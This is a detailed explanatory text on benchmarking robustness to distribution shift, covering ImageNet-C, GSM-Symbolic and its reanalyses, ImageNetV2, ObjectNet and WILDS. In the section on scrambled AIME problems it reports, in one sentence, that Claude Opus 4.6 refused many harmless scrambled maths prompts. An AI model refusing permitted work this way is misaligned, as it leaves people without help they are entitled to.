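In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the work, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) told researchers not to train a network on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discouraged the practice and asked researchers to say clearly if they had done it. The test is meant to measure how well a classifier copes with corruptions it has never seen, as people cope with a new photo filter. A network trained on the test corruptions would get a score that overstates its robustness to anything else.

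Earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite give some support to this worry. Networks trained on one corruption did not become robust to others, even when both were types of blur. A good score on fog after training on fog would therefore be little evidence that a network can handle smoke.

Training on the test is harder to define. The rule permits cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise differs from Gaussian noise only in how the sizes of the random changes are distributed, and the two look much alike. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation) for tuning a classifier before the test, and the 2018 version allowed training on these too. A researcher could follow that rule and still train on corruptions that closely resemble those in the test.

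It is hard to tell whether this inflates the score from how similar two corruptions look. When Hendrycks and Dietterich trained ResNet-50 further with uniform noise, using a method called stability training, its mCE got worse, and it did not become more robust even to the noise corruptions. Adding photographs redrawn in artistic styles to the training set lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the 15 corruptions is an artistic style. The second result is better evidence of general robustness than a gain from training on noise would have been, because the training images were less like the test images. But it is evidence only about synthetic damage and doesn't show whether such gains carry over to natural shifts. Small gains may also be due to chance, since ImageNet-C scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

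### Accuracy and invariance

The mCE is computed from error rates, so it measures accuracy on pairs (T(x), y). A separate property of a predictor is invariance, f(T(x)) = f(x), which means that the transformation does not change the prediction.

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. A tester then darkens the photographs slightly, and 12 of the right answers become wrong while 10 of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, to 78%, but 22 outcomes have changed. More than 22 predictions may have changed, because the classifier can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

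Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a classifier that outputs "cow" for every input is perfectly invariant. Measuring invariance requires the original of each transformed input, as in the contrastive evaluations described earlier, but it doesn't require labels, so a tester can use unannotated photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second collection, ImageNet-P, to measure it directly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that change very gradually. In one type of sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. There are ten types in the main test. With m sequences of n frames each, where x_j^(i) is frame j of sequence i, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the prediction differs:

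FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j=2}^{n} 1[f(x_j^(i)) ≠ f(x_{j−1}^(i))]

Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame rather than the previous one. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's for each of the ten perturbation types and averaging the results gives the mean flip rate.

ResNet-18 changed its answer on 15.6% of the steps when the picture gradually changed in size. When the picture slid one pixel at a time, AlexNet changed its answer on 11% of the steps and ResNet-50 on about 4.8%. Over 30 steps, ResNet-50's rate amounts to about one and a half changes of answer per photograph, although the object is the same and the picture has moved 30 pixels.

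The two collections can rank classifiers differently. ResNet-18 does better than VGG-19 on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 84.7 against 88.9, but VGG-19 is more stable on ImageNet-P, with a mean flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8. A tester who cares about video, where labels that flicker from frame to frame are themselves a problem, would have reason to prefer VGG-19 despite its worse mCE.

### Average-case and worst-case transformations

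ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both average over transformations that the testers fixed in advance. Research on adversarial examples looks for the most harmful change to each input, usually among all changes δ to the pixels that are smaller than some budget b. An input counts as correct only if no permitted change produces an error:

E_P[min_{‖δ‖<b} 1(f(x + δ) = y)]

Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. A classifier could label every clean image correctly but misclassify a different tenth of the images under each of ten transformations. Its average accuracy over the ten transformations would be 90%, but its worst-case accuracy would be zero, because it misclassifies every image under one of them.

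The worst-case search also produces different test images for each classifier, because it targets that classifier's weaknesses. In ImageNet-C, every classifier is tested on the same images, so each score, like an ordinary test score, estimates accuracy on one fixed distribution, P′. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant when somebody may be trying to fool the system, and average-case accuracy is more relevant when weather or cheap lenses degrade the images.

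Training a network to withstand worst-case changes can also help it with common ones. Adversarial Logit Pairing is a training method meant to defend against worst-case changes, though other researchers soon found ways around it. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a small-image version of ImageNet-P to test a network trained with this method, and its flip probability was 41% lower than the ordinary network's.

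### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

When a tester transforms a photograph, the pixels change but the label stays the same. Changing a number in a mathematics problem usually changes the answer, so the tester also has to compute a new y for each new x. A predictor that solves the original problem should also solve the new version, which usually means giving a different answer.

Large language models, which are predictors trained to continue text, do well on GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems using only the four basic operations. Because the problems are public, a model may have seen them during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and set conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a number of people to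 divide evenly. They then generated 50 versions from each template.

The researchers checked the labels fairly thoroughly. A program confirmed that the original numbers satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers also read ten random versions per template and re-read any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before each question.

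| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The two added conditions are meant to make the problem harder. In one question about the price of a phone call, they are a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Lower scores on these harder versions show the limits of a model's ability, and people might score lower on them too.

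When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed both the names and the numbers in the problems, 21 of the 25 models had original scores on the high side of their scores on the new versions. When they changed only the names, the original scores were much closer to the middle. They suggested that some models had seen the test problems in training, and that language models imitate solution steps from their training data without genuine logical reasoning.

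They also reported how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets of new problems, each containing one version of each of the 100 templates. For Gemma2-9B, the standard deviation was about 3 points. If results on the questions in a set vary independently, a standard deviation of s over sets of n questions implies that the model gets one of two versions of a problem right and the other wrong with probability 2ns², which here is 2 × 100 × 0.03² ≈ 18%. So Gemma2-9B often solved a problem with one set of numbers and failed it with another.

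The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats a drop in accuracy after edits such as new character names as a robustness failure, on the grounds that the edits don't change the task's meaning. That reasoning holds only if the new problems are as easy as the old ones and the drop is larger than chance would explain, and both conditions are in doubt for the GSM-Symbolic benchmark.

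Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, using a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty. They found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.6 points, nearly as large as Gemma2-9B's whole drop. They concede in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a test that allows for this uncertainty, though they think such testing adds little to their main point.

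All 25 models were tested on the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have easier numbers than the new versions, every model would tend to score lower on the new versions. This could explain why 21 of the 25 models moved in the same direction, which would rarely happen if each model's score varied independently by chance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new problems contained systematically larger, and therefore harder, numbers (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.12). After they allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. In another experiment, they had the models write short Python programs to do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared, which suggests that it could set up the new problems but was getting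 the arithmetic wrong. For two other models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and with only 100 templates the tests could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

Later tests control the edits more tightly. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems, each an original and a variant that changes either the names or the format of the quantities ("$5" becomes "5 dollars"), so the arithmetic cannot get harder. It counts a "flip" whenever the model solves the original and fails the variant. In the example of the darkened photographs, the flip count would be 12, because it leaves out the 10 changes in the other direction. Without a matching count of improvements, a flip rate can make ordinary inconsistency look like a systematic weakness.

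*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in problems that a model has already solved and recomputes the answers. Because the baseline is 100%, the score can only go down, and a model that solved some of the originals by luck will lose points even if the new numbers are no harder.

### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a clause that should make no difference. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on problems of this type. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem first did not generally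 help.

The result here depends on checking the label, the second step of the procedure. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released these problems, so the new test used clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6, of which 945 were usable. With all 945 included, the original drop reappeared.

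However, many of the clauses were relevant. One stated that three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". Anyone who applies that correction will get a different total, which the test would mark wrong. Another clause gave last month's price alongside the current one. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the 945 clauses irrelevant. On those 117, the three models scored within 2 points of their results without any added clause, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

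This makes it hard to treat the original drops as proof that language models cannot reason, at least for the newer models. It does not fully explain the old results, because the kiwi problem has only one sensible answer and o1-mini got it wrong. The filter may also have removed hard clauses along with the unfair ones, as one of the picture filters in *CNS-Bench* did. GPT-5.5 and a second judge, Claude Opus, agreed only weakly about which clauses to keep (12% against 36%), but the drop disappeared with either judge's selection. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points, so a small drop could have gone undetected.

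### Scrambled competition problems

School arithmetic is now too easy to show differences between the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The transformations keep the numbers and the logic and change only how the text appears. Some reverse the letters of every word, some alternate the words of two different problems, and some write the text back and forth through a grid. The prompt includes the rule for undoing the change, and a short program checks that each transformation is reversible, so the original answer remains correct.

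OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected by the transformations. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, which lowered its accuracy for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ability. The five open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some transformations.

Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as unchanged, since a person with pen and paper could easily decode the text. But the model has to decode the problem as well as solve it within a limit of 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), and an answer that runs past the limit counts as wrong. To avoid the decoding step, they also gave the models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last one. The open models did worse on a problem that came after others, so at least part of their fragility doesn't come from decoding. A low score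 on the scrambled versions still can't show how much of the loss comes from each part of the task.

### Sentence templates moved between subject areas

The transformations so far add something to the input or change its details. A test can also recombine features that were already in the training data, as in the photographs of cows on sand. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this with grammar in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model may still reply "France" to their nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has similar grammar.

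They took facts from Wikipedia about countries, occupations, genres and the like, and used one sentence template for each type of fact. The sentences were deliberately vague (the first thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second), so that only the grammar and the names distinguished one type from another. They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these sentences, and tested whether each model could complete a fact written in the template of a different type. In the terms of *OoD-Bench*, this is a correlation shift, because the templates and the facts are both familiar and only their pairing is new.

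The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

| Wording of the sentence | Usual template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same grammar | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Moving the template while keeping the wording used in training lowered the large model's score by 54 points. The smaller models lost 51 and 41 points, so size did not help. The paraphrases are a useful control because they also have unfamiliar grammar. The large model scored 84% on them, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain its drop to 40%. The smallest model scored only 53% on the paraphrases, so unfamiliarity may explain most of its drop.

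The antonyms reverse the meaning of the sentence, so a model that relied on meaning should no longer give the original answer. The large model still gave it 93% of the time. An accuracy score counts this as a success, and so would a test for invariance, even though the model should have changed its answer.

Shaib and colleagues built a perfect link between grammar and subject into the training data. Their experiment shows that a model will use such a link, but not how often ordinary training data contains one, so they also tested models they had not trained. On a tweet sentiment task using templates from a public set of instructions, GPT-4o scored 69% on synonym versions of its familiar templates and 36% on the others. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

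These drops are much weaker evidence. Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates GPT-4o had seen, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise. Any model will do better on near-copies of questions it got right than on near-copies of questions it got wrong, whether or not it has linked grammar to subject. They acknowledge that they could not confirm whether GPT-4o or Llama-4 had trained on these instructions, and they did not test models that reason step by step before answering. A cleaner version would sort the templates by how often they appear in the training data, which is possible for an open model such as OLMo-2.

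## Repeating the original data collection

A natural shift uses new, unmodified data instead of transforming existing inputs. The mildest kind comes from repeating the original data collection with the same source of images and the same instructions to the annotators. If the repetition is faithful, P′ is almost the same as P, and a predictor should score the same on the new test set as on the old one, apart from sampling error.

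Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the data collection for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Later work has traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the data collection was repeated rather than to the models.

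### The new test sets

The makers of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images that other researchers had gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out pictures that fitted the ten classes, and the makers checked their choices. Recht and colleagues repeated this process with the pictures left over in Tiny Images. One of them did the students' job, looking through the original pictures for each search word and then choosing about 9,000 new candidates. Another checked these and threw out anything unclear. They also matched the mix of search words within each class, because that mix can be unexpected. The most common search word for the airplane pictures, for example, is "stealth bomber". After removing near-copies, they had 2,000 images, compared with 10,000 in the original test set.

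For ImageNet, the researchers repeated the process used to collect the validation set. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name of a class and ticked the pictures that showed an example of that class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The final set, now usually called ImageNetV2, has ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, and the researchers checked them all for wrong labels.

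| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best on the old set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
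| | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which cancels about five years of progress in the ImageNet competition. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old (both in percent):

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63–1.76 and 1.07–1.19, so on both tests the more accurate models lost less.

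### Three gaps

Let L_S be a model's error rate on the old test set S and L_S′ its error rate on the new one. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts, shown here with the signs arranged so that a loss of accuracy is positive:

L_S′ − L_S = (R_P − L_S) + (R_P′ − R_P) + (L_S′ − R_P′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test set understates the true risk because people chose their models by their scores on it. The second is the distribution gap, the difference in true risk between P and P′. The third is the generalization gap, which comes only from the random sampling of S′.

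Sampling error is too small to explain the difference in accuracy. Nobody had used the new images to choose a model, so the ordinary formula applies. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval is at most ±1 percentage point, and the 99.99% interval is at most ±2. For the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, the 95% interval is about ±1.2 points.

Researchers conventionally suspected the adaptivity gap. They had been tuning models on these two test sets for most of a decade, and a design that happens to suit the particular images in S will look better than it is. The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap cannot be separated for a single model because R_P is unknown, so Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop changes from model to model.

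Later models have had more tuning, so they should have a larger adaptivity gap. If half of every point gained on the old test set came from suiting its particular images, and nothing else had changed, each of those points would add only half a point on new images, and the slope would be 0.5. The measured slopes are above 1. Experiments on CIFAR-10 also take less compute than those on the other dataset, so CIFAR-10 has probably had more tuning, yet its slope is steeper.

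This is good evidence against severe overfitting to the old images, but it leaves room for milder forms. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have cost every model about the same amount, which would lower the line without changing its slope. A harder test set can also push the slope above 1 by itself. In terms of errors, the CIFAR-10 line is

new error = 1.69 × old error + 3.7 points

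and a set with more difficult pictures could multiply everyone's errors in this way. A little overfitting, which pulls the slope down, could then go unnoticed.

A more direct experiment also suggests that the adaptivity gap is small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, including CIFAR-10. In each run they tried 30 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, then compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on every benchmark, but the inflation was often smaller than the noise from other sources, such as the random split of the data. When they tuned all the models on the test set, the rankings barely changed. However, 30 settings is far fewer than a whole field tries in ten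 years. With language models, newly written questions can also help show whether the old ones were in the training data.

One possible reason for the small effect is that the models are too alike. Tuning on a test set does harm only if some candidates score much higher on that set than they would on new data from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many of their errors.

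That leaves the distribution gap, but the researchers had trouble finding what had changed. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test images were near-copies of training images, which most models classify almost perfectly. Removing them would lower a model's accuracy from 93% to about (0.93 − 0.08)/0.92 ≈ 92.4%, a loss of 0.6 points, while the actual drop was 8 or 9. Retuning a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data hardly improved accuracy on the other half. The researchers also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The networks had only 3,200 images to learn from, but the result is still a reason to be wary of using such a detector to decide whether a shift matters.

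### Selection frequency

On ImageNet, the researchers did find that what they call selection frequency mattered. This is the share of workers who tick an image when asked whether it shows the class on its label. A low value can mean that the label is wrong, or that the object is small, partly hidden or of an unusual kind.

Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of Flickr candidates. For the main version, they estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the old validation images of each class and drew new images to match it. For another, they accepted any image with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For the easiest version, they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

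| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Choosing easier images was enough to raise scores slightly above the old ones. The 14-point spread between the versions is about as wide as the spread between all the tested convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet. Yet every image in the three versions had passed the check for wrong labels, and a person reading a description of the three procedures might not have expected the scores to differ much.

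In the same measurements, the average selection frequency was 0.71 for the original validation images and 0.73 for the matched version. The matched version should therefore have been about as easy as the original, or slightly easier, yet models scored almost 12 points lower on it.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in how the collections were matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would accept it. Matching two collections on this estimate does not match them on the true frequency.

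They illustrate this with coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, as about one in 1,024 will. In those ten flips, the chosen coins perfectly match pile A, but in another ten they will average five heads. Only new flips can reveal the difference between them and pile A, because the first ten were used to choose the coins.

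The pool of Flickr candidates is like pile B, because it contains many images that most workers would reject. If eight out of ten workers accept one of these candidates, that score is probably partly luck. An old validation image with the same eight votes had already passed ImageNet's own filter, so its true selection frequency is likely to be higher. Pairing the two puts a harder image into the new test set, even though the noise is as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it.

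Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (A beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean α/(α + β) in the first case.) If n workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr

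With α = β = 2, the average is 0.5 in the Flickr pool and 0.6 in ImageNet. With ten workers per image, the mixture is 10/14 ≈ 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr, and its average is 0.57. With forty workers per image, ImageNet's share rises to 91%. The match becomes exact only as the number of workers goes to infinity.

To check this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image, for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the old validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new set had previously averaged 2 points higher than the old one, but now averaged 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers accepted only workers with a good record and put more suitable images in each grid. But the workers saw old and new images side by side without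 knowing which was which, so there is little reason to think these changes favoured the old ones.

The original data contain signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original judgements per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts for a noisier measurement. They also matched on half of the judgements and checked the selected images against the other half. Those images averaged 0.71 on the half used for matching and 0.69 on the other.

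The remaining step was to estimate how models would have done if the match had been right. This is importance weighting again, with selection frequency s as the variable to correct:

adjusted accuracy = ∫ a(s) p_old(s) ds

Here a(s) is a model's accuracy on the new images with true selection frequency s, and p_old is the distribution of s in the old validation set. Nobody can observe s directly, and using the 40-worker averages in its place repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, so Engstrom and colleagues tried two ways of removing the remaining bias. The jackknife recalculates the result with one worker left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the bias. The other method fits curves for the true frequencies and treats the workers' votes as random draws from them.

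| Correction | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the 40-worker averages | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitting the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The last figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but Engstrom and colleagues report that it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible. The crudest correction still removes half of the drop.

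The correction also weakens part of the earlier argument about overfitting. The adjusted ImageNet line has a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09, compared with 1.13 ± 0.05 for the same models before the adjustment. With a slope near 1, there is still no sign that progress on the old test set was illusory, but the results no longer show later models doing better on new images than their old scores would suggest. The margin of error also includes slopes slightly below 1.

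### How much of the drop belongs to the models

On this estimate, about 8 points of the 12-point drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 come from a test set that was harder than intended. The other 3.6 could come from overfitting to the old images, some other difference between the two sets, or further bias. Engstrom and colleagues did not account for some workers ticking more boxes than others. They also suspect that standards changed over the years. The old images satisfied both the workers who originally built ImageNet and those in the replication, while the new images had to satisfy only the second group.

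The correction doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10 because nobody matched its new images by counting votes. Its drop of 3 to 15 points is therefore unchanged. The two researchers who chose the new images may have had slightly different tastes from the original students, but no one has measured this.

Images that are harder for a network aren't necessarily harder for a person, so a harder test set doesn't fully justify the models' lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models, about 5% of each test set. The students averaged 77% on the old images and 78% on the new ones, though the experiment was small, with only 115 new images. For ImageNet, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite a separate study in which people scored about the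 same on both sets. Their group includes three of the four people who built ImageNetV2. They treat the whole gap as a weakness of the models and use ImageNetV2 to measure effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts).

Both readings can be right. The full drop of 12 points is a fair measure of how much worse the models do on a somewhat harder set of properly labelled photographs, but 3.6 points is a better estimate of how much they would lose on new photographs as easy as the old ones.

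The scoring may also explain some of the gap, since top-1 accuracy accepts only the official label even when a photograph fits several classes. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 models, accepting any valid label. The drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and for 78 of the models it was less than 1 point. Selection frequency may not reveal this problem, because workers may readily agree that a crowded picture contains the labelled object, while a model that has to name a single object chooses another (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020).

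Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop results largely from single-label scoring, but their comparison is weakened because the extra labels for the two sets come from different annotation projects. By those labels, 48% of the new images and only 16% of the old ones have more than one valid answer. An earlier study, which they cite, examined 1,000 images from each set and found 34.4% for the new images and 30.0% for the old ones. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted labels more readily, scoring with the extra labels is more lenient on the new images, and that alone would shrink the gap.

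To avoid most of these arguments in future, Recht and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark split off an extra test set at random when they first collect the data, and keep it hidden for several years. The distribution gap would then be zero by construction, so any drop beyond sampling error would be due to adaptivity.

A hidden test set would still favour models that learn a benchmark's labelling habits, since its images would have the same kind of labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the old validation images and collected better labels for them. Recent models had improved substantially less on the new labels than on the original ones.

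## Changing the source, setting or instrument

ImageNetV2 was meant to keep the original collection procedure unchanged, but its photographs still turned out to be harder to classify. Other testers change the procedure on purpose, because the predictor will be used with other cameras, in other places and on other people. They may pay people to take new photographs to order, or test on data from another hospital or a later year. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, tested classifiers of eye disease on images from a type of retinal camera that was not used for the training data.

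Testing a classifier at a new hospital often changes many things at once. The hospital may have older patients, darker tissue stains and a sharper scanner, so if accuracy falls, the cause is unclear. Finding it takes a further experiment, such as scanning the same slides on both the old and new scanners to measure the scanner's effect.

### ObjectNet

Photographs on Flickr mostly show objects in their usual places and the right way up. To avoid this bias, for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app named an object and randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box showed the worker how to turn the object. The app showed no example pictures because these might have led workers to pick typical-looking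 objects.

The 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs, of which the researchers kept 50,000. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen showing the object, and the researchers removed these because they are very easy for models. Reviewers rejected other photographs only if they clearly violated the instructions, to avoid favouring pictures that are easy for people.

ObjectNet has 313 kinds of household object, and 113 of them match ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, and compared their accuracy on ObjectNet's and ImageNet's photographs of these 113 classes. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, by both top-1 and top-5 measures. ResNet-152's first choice was correct for only 29% of the objects. In a preliminary test, seven people identified the objects in each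 scene correctly about 95% of the time.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the unusual rooms, angles and rotations. They ranked these conditions for each class by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the rankings over the classes. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, by 15 between the best and worst angles, and by 20 between the best and worst rotations. They report that using only the best conditions brings accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level.

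However, ranking conditions by their results produces a gap even if the conditions make no difference. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error on 40 photographs is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 7 points. The best and worst of four such measurements differ by about two standard errors on average, or 14 points, so chance could account for nearly all of the 15-point gap between rooms. Ranking the rooms on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this bias, as Engstrom and colleagues did with the workers' votes on ImageNetV2.

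ObjectNet's photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways that nobody controlled, including the phone cameras, the indoor light and the clutter. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected mainly to the clutter. Most ImageNet photographs show one object from close up. An ObjectNet photograph may show a banana among many other things on a kitchen counter, and a network that names one of those gets no credit. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran the networks on only the part of the image inside it.

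Accuracy on the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the full photographs. When Borji ran the same code on both, the gain was 20 to 30 points, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The second estimate is larger because Borji's scores on the full photographs were lower than the published ones. A possible reason is that Barbu and colleagues had combined predictions from several altered copies of each image. Even adding 25 points to the best published scores would leave the networks well short of their ImageNet accuracy, so the use of full photographs can explain only part of the drop.

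Cropping also makes the object larger, so the gain could come from the larger size as much as from removing clutter. The cropped photographs of inked moles had the same problem. Borji also looked through the collection and judged many of the images hard even for people, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% human accuracy that Barbu and colleagues measured.

Finally, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs, which their licence forbids anyone else to do. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other image collections, 8 photographs per class had typically added about 37 percentage points. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the controlled conditions and not from a superficial feature of the images that a network could quickly learn. Retraining only the last layer can't show whether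 ObjectNet is simply a harder test, on which a network would do badly wherever its training images came from, because the earlier layers still extract the same features.

### New hospitals, cameras and countries

ObjectNet's makers created unusual conditions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, looked for shifts that already occur in practice and turned ten of them into standard tests. Every example in WILDS belongs to a domain d, such as a hospital or a country, with its own distribution P_d. The training and test distributions are mixtures of these:

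P = Σ_d q_d P_d and P′ = Σ_d q′_d P_d

where q_d and q′_d are the shares of each domain. In some of the tests, the same domains appear in both mixtures but in different proportions, and a tester could estimate the new score by reweighting. In others, the test domains have a share of zero in training, and reweighting fails for the same reason it failed for cows on sand.

The table shows four of the ten tests. Higher scores are better, and the comparison score estimates how well a model does without the shift.

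| Task | What is new in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
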